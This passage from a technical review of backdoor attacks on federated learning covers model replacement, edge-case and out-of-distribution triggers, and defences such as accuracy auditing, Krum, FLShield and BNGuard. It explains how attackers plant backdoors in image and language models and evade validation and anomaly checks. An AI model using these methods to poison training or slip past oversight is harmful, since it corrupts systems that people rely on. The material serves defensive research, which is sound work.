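For the image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images among the 100 participants using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9, and the server picked 10 participants at random in each round. Only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. It trained $X$ on them together with correctly labelled ordinary pictures, which kept the model accurate on the main task.

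The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit comments. The participants were 83,293 users who each made between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The model was a recurrent network with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The researchers measured its main-task accuracy on 5,034 posts from the previous month. The attacker trained the model only on the last word of the trigger sentence, so $X$ stayed similar to the current global model.

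In the single-shot test, one attacker took part in one round, with five rounds of ordinary training before it and 95 after. Backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100% at once and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. An attacker who poisoned its training data without scaling the update failed to plant the backdoor. On the image task, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack round and then rose again as honest training continued. A server that tracked the global model's validation accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

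The same attack can plant several backdoors at once. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained one word-prediction model on ten trigger sentences and submitted it in a single round. The new global model completed each sentence as the attacker wanted at least 90% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. They call this drop negligible because accuracy on the task fluctuates anyway. If they mean percentage points, that is less clear, because an unattacked model predicts only about one word in five correctly, so a full point would be a twentieth of its correct answers.

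An attacker who controls more clients gets selected more often. On the image task, model replacement with 1% of the participants achieved as much as poisoned data alone with 20%. On Reddit, 0.01% of the participants, or about eight users, were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. At that level, most rounds would contain no malicious update, so a server that checked only occasional rounds would probably miss the attack.

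### Which validation scores a scaled update changes

Scoring the new global model's accuracy doesn't detect model replacement, because the attacker trained the backdoored model $X$ to be accurate. Scoring each client's effect on the average model's accuracy doesn't detect it either. The new global model is $X$ plus the honest clients' step with the malicious client, and would be the current global model $G_t$ plus the same step without that client. Both are accurate, so the malicious client's measured effect is close to zero.

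The attacker submits $G_t + \frac{N}{\eta}(X - G_t)$, a model on the line from the old global model through the backdoored model $X$ but 100 times as far out, and has not made sure that this model is accurate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that scaling may reduce main-task accuracy, and they say that rejecting updates with abnormally low accuracy is a plausible way to detect scaling. They also found that submissions with smaller scaling factors were more accurate. An accuracy check on each update therefore offers some protection against the crudest version of the attack, in which one client submits the whole change in one round.

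This advantage disappears if the attacker needs less scaling. When several malicious clients split the change in one round, each submission stayed closer to the global model. On the word task, the attack then reached high backdoor accuracy while the submitted models scored normally. For some trigger sentences, the backdoored model was almost identical to the global model, but for others, staying that close kept backdoor accuracy below 100% because averaging destroyed part of the backdoor.

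Splitting the change among several clients also requires the attacker to control more of them. The server chooses clients at random, so to average five of the 100 clients in each round, an attacker must control 5% of the population. For the Reddit task, that is more than 4,000 users, compared with one for the single-shot attack. A per-update check can therefore force an attacker to compromise more clients, even if it cannot stop one who already controls enough.

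### Accuracy auditing and the honest spread

The server's ability to use even this advantage depends on the accuracy of honest submissions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this for the image task while testing *accuracy auditing*, their name for rejecting submissions with unusually low main-task accuracy. They began at round 10,000, when the global model was 91% accurate, and ran 100 more rounds. They considered this the best time for the check, because client models become more similar to the global model as it converges. Even so, 28 of the 100 participants at least once submitted a model with only 10% accuracy.

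The least accurate honest submission does no better than giving every image the same label. To accept all the honest submissions, the server would have to tolerate accuracy up to 81 percentage points below the global model's. It would then reject only models that did worse than guessing, and a scaled update that had lost all its main-task accuracy could still pass. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that accuracy auditing "fails completely" for image models.

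Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The 28 clients each submitted a chance-level model at least once, but the paper does not report how many such submissions there were. With 10 clients in each of 100 rounds, the server received 1,000 submissions, or about 10 per client. If each of the 28 clients had one bad round, only 2.8% of submissions were at chance level, and a server could reject those without losing much. The true share may be much higher. The paper does say that no client submitted such a model every time, so rejecting individual submissions would not have permanently excluded any client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state that excluding all the low-accuracy contributions would have produced a poor global model, but they do not describe a run without them.

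They attribute the low accuracy to the uneven distribution of classes among clients and the high learning rate in local training. Uneven data is inherent in federated learning, and they found that making it more uneven increased the number of clients with low-accuracy submissions. But the server sets the learning rate, and a lower one late in training would presumably narrow the spread in accuracy among honest models. The result is therefore good evidence that honest models can score as badly as any malicious one, but the 28% figure does not apply to federated learning in general.

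### Attackers who train against the accuracy check

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) asked whether a single malicious client could change the global model's answer on one chosen input while its update still passed two checks, one on validation accuracy and one on its distance from the other clients' updates.

Their accuracy check compares the submitted model with $B_i$, the new global model without client $i$. The server flags client $i$ unless

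$$\text{Acc}(B_i) - \text{Acc}(G_t + u_i) < \tau .$$

The printed formula reverses the two accuracies, so a model that got every answer wrong would pass, but the accompanying text describes the rule as given here. The experiments used a tolerance $\tau$ of 10 percentage points.

The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothes and shoes in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. All ten clients took part in every round. The attacker wanted the global model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker, without using a trigger. Bhagoji and colleagues drew all clients' data from the same distribution because this makes a malicious update easier to tell apart from the honest ones.

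In the plain attack, the malicious client trained only on the mislabelled sandal and multiplied the resulting update by ten. From the third round onward, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, yet it still converged to good validation accuracy. The submitted model's accuracy was never within 10 percentage points of the global model's, so the check would have flagged it every time. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a submitted model's accuracy can differ widely from the global model's.

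A second version of the attack added two terms to the attacker's objective, the loss on the client's ordinary data and a penalty for deviating from the other clients' previous average update. It gave extra weight only to the part of the objective that concerned the sandal. The submitted model passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. A third version alternated between training on the sandal and training for stealth. Its submissions had almost the same validation accuracy as the global model, and the attack still succeeded from the second round.

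The pass rate of 10 out of 15 depends on the server's tolerance for differences in accuracy. When all clients have similar data, the accuracies of honest updates probably lie within a few points of each other, so the server could have used a stricter tolerance and caught more of the malicious updates. Bhagoji and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies among honest updates, which the server would need to know to set the tolerance. The pass rate also seems to come from comparing accuracy curves after the fact, not from runs in which the server discarded the flagged updates.

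Missing five rounds could weaken the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the method of Bhagoji and colleagues makes the model forget the backdoor quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They add that the method changes the answer on only one picture, whereas a semantic backdoor covers every picture with a given feature. Bhagoji and colleagues object in turn that scaling the whole update does not work before the global model has converged. Both criticisms are fair, but neither shows that the accuracy check works, since the alternating attack passed it without missing a round.

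### Main-task accuracy in comparisons from 2025

More recent work mostly reports the accuracy of the global model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) provides the most useful kind of comparison, between the same system with and without an attack. The attack keeps the change in each layer no larger than the latest change to the global model, rather than enlarging the malicious update. The experiment ran for 300 rounds, and 10 of the 100 clients took part in each round, including one malicious client. The trigger was a small square of pixels.

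The table gives the global model's main-task accuracy in per cent under seven defences, first without the attack and then with it. VGG19 and ResNet18 are standard image networks, and CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What the server compares | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates | 73.55 → 78.03 | 77.69 → 76.49 | 57.02 → 58.73 |
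| FLTrust | Angle to an update from trusted data | 83.99 → 83.84 | 81.27 → 80.33 | 60.98 → 61.14 |
| FLAME | Angles between updates | 62.04 → 63.46 | 74.84 → 73.06 | 56.37 → 55.87 |
| Multi-Metrics | Three distance measures | 73.92 → 75.42 | 72.11 → 73.16 | 52.99 → 53.55 |
| DnC | Main directions of variation | 82.72 → 81.30 | 79.16 → 78.83 | 64.17 → 63.43 |
| RLR | Signs of the weight changes | 77.62 → 77.90 | 75.55 → 74.77 | 57.17 → 56.58 |
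| FLARE | Hidden representations | 84.76 → 84.56 | 77.96 → 77.82 | 59.63 → 59.07 |

Accuracy is lower with the attack in 13 of the 21 pairs and higher in 8. The largest fall is 1.8 points, and the average change is close to zero. Averaged over the run, the backdoor worked on more than 91% of triggered images in every case. The accuracies with the attack are means over five runs, with standard deviations of up to 2 points, so most of the differences could be chance. The 4.5-point gain under Multi-Krum is larger, and the paper does not explain it. The paper gives no accuracy without the attack for plain averaging with no defence.

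The choice of defence affects accuracy far more than the attack does. Without any attacker, VGG19 reaches 84.76% accuracy under FLARE but only 62.04% under FLAME. A server cannot use a fixed accuracy level to judge whether a model is behaving normally, because normal accuracy depends so much on the rest of the system. Published baselines for CIFAR-10 differ almost as widely. Dao and colleagues' unattacked ResNet-18 converged at 74.01%, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a global model at 91%, so accuracy can be meaningfully compared only within one paper.

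Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *Attack of the Tails*, tried to directly separate the backdoor from the main task in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. They argue that using a fixed pixel pattern or an adversarial perturbation as the trigger ties the two tasks together, so honest updates gradually dilute the backdoor. Their attack, EDBA, keeps adjusting the trigger during training to make the model's outputs on the same image with and without the trigger as different as possible. A penalty on distance from the global model limits the size of the update.

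The attack was designed mainly to make the backdoor last, but separating the backdoor from the features that the main task uses can also affect validation scores. If the backdoor interferes little with those features, the model behaves more like its clean counterpart on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the attacked model reached 93.18% main-task accuracy and misclassified every triggered image.

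The paper's table of attacks and defences has no row for a model trained without an attack. A rough substitute is the run with unscaled BadNets, an older attack that poisons the training data with a fixed pixel pattern, because the attack failed. Its success rate was 9.43%, about what guessing would give. The global model's accuracy in that run was 93.46%, only 0.28 points higher than with EDBA. Ordinary scaling by a factor of ten also planted a backdoor that worked every time, with the global model's accuracy at 92.35%.

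These 2025 figures are for the global model, and none of the three papers tests a rule that rejects individual submissions by their validation accuracy. Submissions from attacks without scaling probably score much better than a fully scaled one because they stay closer to the global model, but this is an inference. The direct measurements are still those from 2018.

One indirect measurement of how a backdoor affects a single update's accuracy comes from Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours. Krum uses no average, so one client's submission becomes the next global model. With EDBA under Krum, the global model was 89.98% accurate and the backdoor worked every time. With the scaling attack, accuracy was 92.97% and the backdoor's success rate was 9.74%, which suggests that Krum mostly picked honest updates. The backdoor might have caused the 3-point difference in accuracy,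 an effect that averaging normally hides. The difference might equally be chance, because accuracy under Krum varied by almost 50 points between attacks.

### When the global model does lose accuracy

Some attacks also lower the global model's accuracy, and one reason is that the attacker neglects ordinary data. When Bhagoji and colleagues repeated their plain attack on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy fell from 84.8% to about 80%. The alternating attack, which also trains on ordinary records, kept accuracy at 84%, but the model's confidence in the attacker's answer was lower, at around 0.7. The plain attack also reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker tried to change ten answers instead of one, and alternating training again restored it.

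The server's rule for combining updates can also expose the damage. When the server used Krum, it chose the plain attack's update in 34 of 40 rounds. That update was no longer averaged with nine others, and the global model's validation accuracy became extremely low. With the alternating attack, Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, but the global model still converged to good accuracy.

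Wang and colleagues report several larger losses on CIFAR-10. IBA in the table is an attack that trains a separate network to generate its triggers. Norm clipping, the usual defense against scaling, limits the length of updates.

| Attack | Defence | Main-task accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | None | 88.66 | 99.42 |
| Scaling | Norm clipping | 87.40 | 10.31 |
| IBA | FLAME | 64.21 | 21.28 |
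| BadNets | Krum | 43.79 | 22.76 |

IBA without a defence is the only case here where a server might have noticed a working backdoor from the score, because its accuracy is almost 5 points below that of the failed BadNets run. The other three rows have the lowest accuracy, but their backdoors mostly failed. A drop in the score may therefore come from a defence that handles uneven data poorly, or from an attack that lowered accuracy without planting its backdoor.

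Defences can lower accuracy even when there is no attacker. Dao and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters from 3,550 writers and measured 74.8% accuracy with plain averaging but only 54.1% when the server took the median of each weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a smaller drop on Reddit, from 19.3% to 16.2%, after replacing averaging with a median-based rule. A server that switched to such a rule because it suspected an attack would lose far more accuracy than most backdoors would cause it to lose.

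The last kind of accuracy drop is temporary. Dao and colleagues tested model replacement on ALBERT, a compact language model trained to classify tweets as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 72.69% before the attack. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, which trained only on poisoned tweets. Accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, which a server might well notice if it scored the global model every round. But accuracy recovered while the attack was still under way, and the backdoor kept working more than 95% of the time for 200 rounds after the attack ended. A server that took the recovery to mean the problem had passed would have kept the backdoored model.

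## Backdoors on rare and out-of-distribution inputs

A validation set drawn from CIFAR-10 may contain a few of the green cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as triggers. An attacker can avoid this risk by choosing a kind of input that the dataset lacks. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues used photographs of one airline's planes and digits in old Swedish handwriting. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) used inputs from entirely outside the task, such as handwritten digits in a system that classifies photographs.

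### What counts as an edge case

Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ a *p-edge-case set* if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}},$$

where $P_X$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and $p$ is small but greater than zero. The labels $y$ can be anything, so the attacker is free to choose wrong ones.

Here $p$ limits the probability of each individual input, whereas in the earlier bound on accuracy it was the probability of the whole trigger region. Almost no photograph appears twice, so the definition, read literally, also covers ordinary pictures of cats. Inputs that are individually rare can also be common as a group. A million different images, each with a probability of one in ten million, would make up 10% of the data. A backdoor has little effect on the validation score only if the inputs that trigger it are rare as a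 group, which the definition does not guarantee.

In practice, Wang and colleagues judge rarity with a density estimate. They pass ordinary inputs through a trained network and record $h(x)$, the activations of the penultimate layer, which is the last one before the class scores. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these activations, with as many components as there are classes:

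$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}\big(h(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k\big).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are its mean and covariance. A candidate image with a very low $\hat p(x)$ counts as an edge case.

In the check on a digit classifier, test digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had much higher densities than digits from ARDIS, which come from 15,000 Swedish church records that priests wrote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. For the planes, the evidence of rarity is simply that CIFAR-10 has no pictures of that airline.

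The estimate measures how unusual an input's activations are, which can differ from how rarely the input occurs. If a network had learned to ignore paint colour, a plane in rare colours would produce similar activations to other planes, and the check would class it as common. Low density still helps the attacker because of the earlier lower bound on the size of the weight change.

### Southwest planes and Swedish sevens

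For the image task, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes from Google Images, shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and set 49 aside for testing. They then added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gave them 784 training images and 196 test images. The attacker labelled its training images "truck". The researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 200 clients, and the server picked ten of them per round. Training started from a nine-layer network that was already 77.68% accurate. In the standard test, one attacker took part in every tenth round.

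In the digit task, the attacker labelled sevens from ARDIS as ones and mixed 66 of them with 100 ordinary digits. The model started at 88% accuracy, and 30 of the 3,383 clients took part in each round. The attacker used the same approach in three other tasks, mislabelling photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume, labelling admiring tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and training a word-prediction model to complete sentences about Athens with words such as "rude" and "terrible".

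The weakest attacker changed only its training data. A stronger one also kept its model within a fixed distance of the global model during training, and a third also scaled its update, as in model replacement, while staying within that distance. Wang and colleagues found that both data-only and distance-limited backdoors worked and lasted, even when only 0.5 to 1% of clients were malicious. When the attacker took part in only one round out of 100, the backdoor still took hold but needed longer training.

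Wang and colleagues present these results as curves, so exact figures are easier to get from later experiments. *Defending the Edge* (2025), which proposes its own defence, ran an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with all clients' data drawn from the same distribution.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy without attack (%) | Main-task accuracy with attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
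| None | 88.71 | 88.14 | 89.76 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.12 | 75.91 | 84.26 |
| FLAME | 87.94 | 84.63 | 13.84 |
| FLTrust | 88.35 | 86.16 | 9.74 |
| RLR | 79.26 | 77.75 | 2.84 |

With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on nine out of ten edge-case images, and main-task accuracy fell by only 0.57 points. With FLTrust, the attack mostly failed, yet accuracy fell more, by 2.19 points. With Multi-Krum, the backdoor kept working but accuracy fell by 11 points, so a server that also monitored the global model's accuracy would probably have noticed a problem.

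FLTrust needs clean data on the server, as validation scoring does, but it compares the directions of updates. The low attack success rate against FLTrust therefore shows that clean data can help against edge-case backdoors, but not that a validation score would.

### The missing test of validation scoring

Wang and colleagues tested five defences, none of which scores a model on validation data: clipping long updates, Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median of the submitted models, and adding weak random noise to the average. The distance-limited attackers got past clipping, both versions of Krum and the median. Krum even strengthened the attack, because whenever it picked the malicious model it discarded all the honest ones. The data-only attacker got past clipping and the median, but on the image task Krum and Multi-Krum rejected its updates because they were too far from the others.

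The claim that such an attack would also pass a validation check is an inference. It assumes that the validation images, like CIFAR-10, include no Southwest planes and that the attack does not change predictions on other images. Wang and colleagues come close to this inference when they remark that edge-case backdoors tend to go unnoticed if people judge a system by aggregate performance.

A network that learns to call a Southwest plane a truck may also begin to mistake other planes for trucks. Planes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if predictions for 5% of ordinary planes changed from right to wrong, accuracy on planes would fall by 5 points but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.5. The drop could easily go unnoticed in an overall score but might show up in separate scores for each class.

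The main-task curves show the accuracy of the global model. The paper does not report the accuracy of the malicious submissions on their own, which matters if the server scores each submission separately. A submission close to the global model probably scores about the same as that model, because of the flatness described earlier. The data-only attacker's updates had much larger norms, so its submissions may well have scored worse.

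*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test. In its defence, also called FLShield, the server blends similar updates and sends the blends to other clients, which measure how each blend changes the loss on every class in their own data. The server ranks the blends by their result on their worst class, keeps the better half, and averages the client updates that went into them.

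They repeated the Southwest attack on CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients malicious in their default set-up. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 85.71%. The two versions of FLShield reduced it to 9.18% and 7.65%, compared with 8.67% when they removed every malicious update by hand. These percentages match 168, 18, 15 and 17 of the 196 test images that Wang and colleagues created, so the last three results differ by only a few images. Because the model trained without malicious updates still mistook about 9% of these planes for trucks, the 9.74% under FLTrust in the table above may be no more than the ordinary error rate.

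FLShield succeeded even though the validating clients had CIFAR-10 images, which include no Southwest planes. It therefore probably detected a side effect of the attack. In tests with a different backdoor, Kabir and colleagues found that a malicious model's score fell as the share of poisoned examples in its training data rose. They explain that poisoned examples replace ordinary ones, so the model improves less on the main task than honest models do. A malicious client that still did all its ordinary training would not show this deficit.

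The result is still evidence that validation can sometimes stop an edge-case attack. However, the federation had a far larger share of malicious clients than the 0.5 to 5% that Wang and colleagues studied, and the rule scored loss separately for each class. A server that checked only overall accuracy would have had much less information for detecting the attack.

### Correctly labelled examples and smaller models

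In the main experiments, only the attacker had edge-case images. Wang and colleagues then gave some of these images, correctly labeled, to honest clients. The attacker held 100%, 50% or 10% of the images. When it held 50%, about 2% of honest clients shared the rest, and when it held 10%, about 5% did. On all five tasks, the attack became less effective as honest clients held more of the images, presumably because their training undid part of the backdoor each time they took part.

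At 50%, however, the attack was still fairly strong, so a handful of honest clients with the right labels can evidently weaken an edge-case backdoor without removing it. On the image task, the server picks ten of 200 clients per round, and the attacker takes part about once in every ten rounds. Honest clients making up 2% of the total, about four clients, would together take part about twice in that time, and the ten clients at 5% would take part about five times.

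This finding is a further problem for a server that relies on validation data. If the server collects its examples from the same population as its clients, it is most likely to have inputs that honest clients also have, where the backdoor is already harder to plant. When an attacker chooses inputs that nobody else has, honest training does not counteract the backdoor, and the server very probably has no validation examples of those inputs either.

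Smaller models are also harder to backdoor. Wang and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the convolutional layers in their image network. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most of these layers. The backdoor was easier to insert in the wide network and harder in the narrow one. The same was true of their tweet classifier, which they built with layers of 25, 50, 100 and 200 units. The attack succeeded easily with 100 units or more and was harder with fewer.

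These results fit the earlier argument about spare capacity. The smaller models were also less accurate on the main task, and the experiments do not identify a size that eliminates the backdoor and keeps the model usable.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Krum stopped the data-only attacker, but it also excluded honest clients that held Southwest images. Wang and colleagues divided these images among the attacker and ten honest clients and counted how often the server used each client's update. Krum never selected any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which accepts several updates per round, occasionally selected honest clients with Southwest images, but only when more than one of them were in the same round.

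To measure the harm, they used the *accuracy parity ratio*, the lowest accuracy of the global model on any client's data divided by the highest:

$$\text{parity ratio} = \frac{\min_i a_i}{\max_i a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy on client $i$'s data. A ratio of 1 means that the model works equally well for everybody. In the test, which Wang and colleagues ran for 50 rounds, one attacker and 91 honest clients took part in every round. One honest client had 588 additional pictures of planes from another airline, WOW, all with the correct label.

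Krum rejected both this client and the attacker. The backdoor stayed weak, but the global model could not recognise the WOW planes, and the parity ratio was low. Without a defence, the parity ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded. Random noise had a similar drawback. It could remove the backdoor, but higher noise levels reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images, including ordinary planes.

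Krum cannot separate the two clients because it compares only distances between updates. Training on unfamiliar planes moves a model away from the others whether the planes are labelled "airplane" or "truck". A validation set does contain labels, so adding rare inputs to it might help. If the server had correctly labelled Southwest planes, an honest client trained on such planes would tend to raise accuracy on them, and the attacker would lower it.

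Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the server would have to score the rare images separately. Adding 49 Southwest photographs to the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set would hardly help, because even a backdoor that worked on all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.5 points. If the server scored the photographs separately, their accuracy could drop by up to 100 points. But that score would be noisy, because each changed answer moves it by about 2 points, and updates from honest clients that have never seen such planes may change several answers in either direction. A complete backdoor would stand out from this variation, but one that an attacker inserts gradually over many rounds might not.

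The larger difficulty is that a validation set covers only the kinds of rare input that the server thought to include. A set with Southwest planes gives little information about an update that concerns WOW planes. Krum rejected the honest WOW client. A server using this validation set probably would not, provided that the client's model was still accurate on ordinary images, but it would not detect a backdoor on WOW planes either. Adding rare inputs to the validation set could therefore avoid some of Krum's unfairness, but it would protect only the kinds of input added.

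### Triggers from outside the task

An edge-case image still belongs to one of the model's classes. Xu and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a model that generalises well may classify the image correctly despite the poisoning. They instead use *out-of-distribution* data, which comes from outside the main task's distribution. Each malicious client replaces part of its data with such inputs and gives them all the same label from the main task. In their example, a traffic-sign recognition system treats a roadside tree or house number as a sign, without anyone having to attach a sticker to it.

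In most of their experiments, the main task was to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the triggers were handwritten digits from MNIST. A handwritten seven has no correct label when the choices are classes such as planes, cats and trucks. Accuracy is undefined on these inputs, so the server cannot add them to an ordinary validation set, though it can use such data as a probe. Honest clients also have no correctly labelled examples that could undo the backdoor.

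Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded inputs with a probability of zero because they considered out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect than rare ones. That is true for someone who can look at the inputs, but a federated learning server sees only the models that clients have trained on them. Detection would have to wait until the finished system receives an out-of-distribution input, such as a digit instead of a photograph.

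The plain version of the attack produces models that differ visibly from honest ones. In a test on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted only 5.5% of the malicious updates and FLAME only 4.5%. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier version, *SoDa*. The malicious client first trains an honest model on its own clean data, which serves as the clean counterpart from the earlier argument. It then trains the malicious model with penalties for moving away from the honest one in distance or direction.

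With SoDa, Multi-Krum accepted 60.5% of the malicious updates but only 47.4% of the honest ones. FLAME accepted 63.3% of the malicious updates.

### Main-task accuracy under SoDa

The main experiments had 20 clients, four of them malicious, or nine in a more extreme version. Attack success here means the share of MNIST test digits that the global model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The table compares plain averaging with an ideal defence that removes every malicious update. Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 91.93% on CIFAR-10 and 71.12% on CIFAR-100.

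| Dataset | Malicious clients | Main-task accuracy, plain averaging (%) | Main-task accuracy, malicious updates removed (%) | Attack success, plain averaging (%) | Attack success, malicious updates removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 91.80 | 91.13 | 99.03 | 5.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 91.75 | 90.28 | 99.96 | 10.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 71.13 | 69.45 | 97.63 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45% | 70.54 | 66.34 | 98.94 | 0.00 |

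With 20% of clients malicious, the attack changed main-task accuracy by −0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and +0.01 points on CIFAR-100. These changes are too small to reveal a backdoor. The comparison with the ideal defence is even less favourable to validation scoring, because in all four rows the global model was 0.67 to 4.20 points more accurate with the malicious updates than without them. This is probably because malicious clients also train on ordinary photographs, which the federation loses when the server excludes those clients.

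A server that judged these clients by their effect on validation accuracy would thus have some reason to keep them. This evidence is indirect because it covers the malicious clients as a group over all of training. A single client's effect in one round would be much smaller, and Xu and colleagues did not measure the validation accuracy of individual submissions.

They tested eight existing defences, none of which scores models on validation data. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was above 99% on both datasets under seven of them. The eighth, the geometric median, reduced it to 66.92% on CIFAR-10 and 78.14% on CIFAR-100, but main-task accuracy under the median also dropped during the attack by about 4 and 7 points respectively.

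In a larger CIFAR-10 experiment, with 100 clients and 20 of them in each round, the defences did better when all clients had similar data. Multi-Krum held the attack success rate to 8.30% and FLAME held it to 10.27%. When the researchers divided the classes unevenly among clients, the rate rose to almost 100% under both defences, because honest updates differed so much from one another that the malicious ones no longer stood out. Variation among honest updates makes it hard to set a validation threshold for the same reason.

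### Reading batch-normalisation statistics

Xu and colleagues also propose a defence, *BNGuard*, which uses a trace that the out-of-distribution inputs leave in the model. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which during training rescale each channel of their input using the channel's mean and variance over the current batch. These layers also keep running averages of the mean and variance, which the network uses after training. The running averages are part of the model, so the server receives them along with the weights.

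A short calculation shows why they are informative. Suppose that a channel has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on ordinary inputs, and mean $\mu'$ and variance $\sigma'^2$ on out-of-distribution inputs. If the latter make up a fraction $r$ of a client's data, the values for the mixture are

$$\text{mean} = \mu + r(\mu' - \mu), \qquad \text{variance} = (1-r)\sigma^2 + r\sigma'^2 + r(1-r)(\mu' - \mu)^2 .$$

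With $r$ = 0.2, means of 0 and 1, and both variances equal to 1, the mean shifts from 0 to 0.2 and the variance from 1 to 1.16. The calculation uses neither the labels nor the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, so these shifts can remain when the validation score is normal.

BNGuard takes the running means and variances from the first batch-normalisation layer of each submitted model. It summarises each list by its mean and variance, which gives four numbers per client. K-means clustering then divides the clients into two groups, and the server averages only the updates from the larger one. This relies on malicious clients being in the minority. The server needs no validation data, and the check took 0.3 seconds in a timing test.

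On CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly with Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, SoDa's success rate was 8.72%, 7.90% and 6.74% under BNGuard, and above 99% each time under FLAME. On CIFAR-100, the rate under BNGuard was at most 0.12%. BNGuard's main-task accuracy was usually close to or above that of the other defences, but at the most uneven CIFAR-10 setting it was 72.20%, compared with 75.91% under FLAME.

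BNGuard's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it uses. With the first layer, it accepted 99.2% of honest updates and 1.5% of malicious ones, averaged over three experiments. With a middle layer, it accepted 66.9% of honest updates and 51.6% of malicious ones, and with the last layer, 73.5% and 54.9%. Xu and colleagues explain that the first layer is closest to the raw input, and that later layers transform the data in ways that blur the difference.

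To test whether BNGuard works only because MNIST digits look so unlike photographs, Xu and colleagues also used house numbers from street photographs as triggers in a system that recognises German traffic signs. The attack succeeded 5.11% of the time under BNGuard, 93.91% under Multi-Krum and 96.48% under FLAME. BNGuard also worked with several network architectures, but less well with MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, 8.75% of malicious updates got through and the attack succeeded 13.31% of the time.

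The clustering method matters more than Xu and colleagues suggest. When they replaced K-means with DBSCAN, which groups points by density, the server accepted 36% of the malicious updates on unevenly divided CIFAR-100, compared with 2.5% with K-means. But K-means always produces two groups, so the server would discard the smaller group even in a round without any malicious clients.

BNGuard also depends on numbers that the clients themselves submit. The experiments assume an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, so they do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knows how it operates.

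BNGuard would not have worked on Wang and colleagues' image network, because they removed its batch-normalisation layers, which can lower accuracy in federated training. Even with such layers, the Southwest attack might leave little trace, because photographs of Southwest planes have much the same colours and edges as other photographs of planes. Xu and colleagues tested BNGuard only on triggers from outside the task.

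Honest clients with unusual data could again suffer. In the experiments on uneven data, clients had different proportions of each class, but all their pictures came from the same collection. Real clients' pictures may also look different. A hospital with an older scanner, for example, would produce images with different brightness and contrast, which could shift the first layer's statistics without any attack. BNGuard was not tested with such clients, so its 99% acceptance rate for honest updates may not apply to them.

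## Checking errors class by class: BaFFLe and FLShield

Total accuracy tends to hide a backdoor's side effects because most validation images are unrelated to the attacked class. Counting errors separately for each class gives the server a better chance of detecting these effects. The defences BaFFLe and FLShield do this, and both ask clients to run the test on their own data. They provide the strongest evidence that clean labelled data can sometimes expose a backdoor.

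### Eight wrong cars in a thousand images

Suppose a validation set has 100 images of each of 10 classes, and an attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. No validation image shows such a wall, but the poisoned model now also mistakes 8 ordinary cars for birds. Total accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points, while accuracy on cars falls by 8 points.

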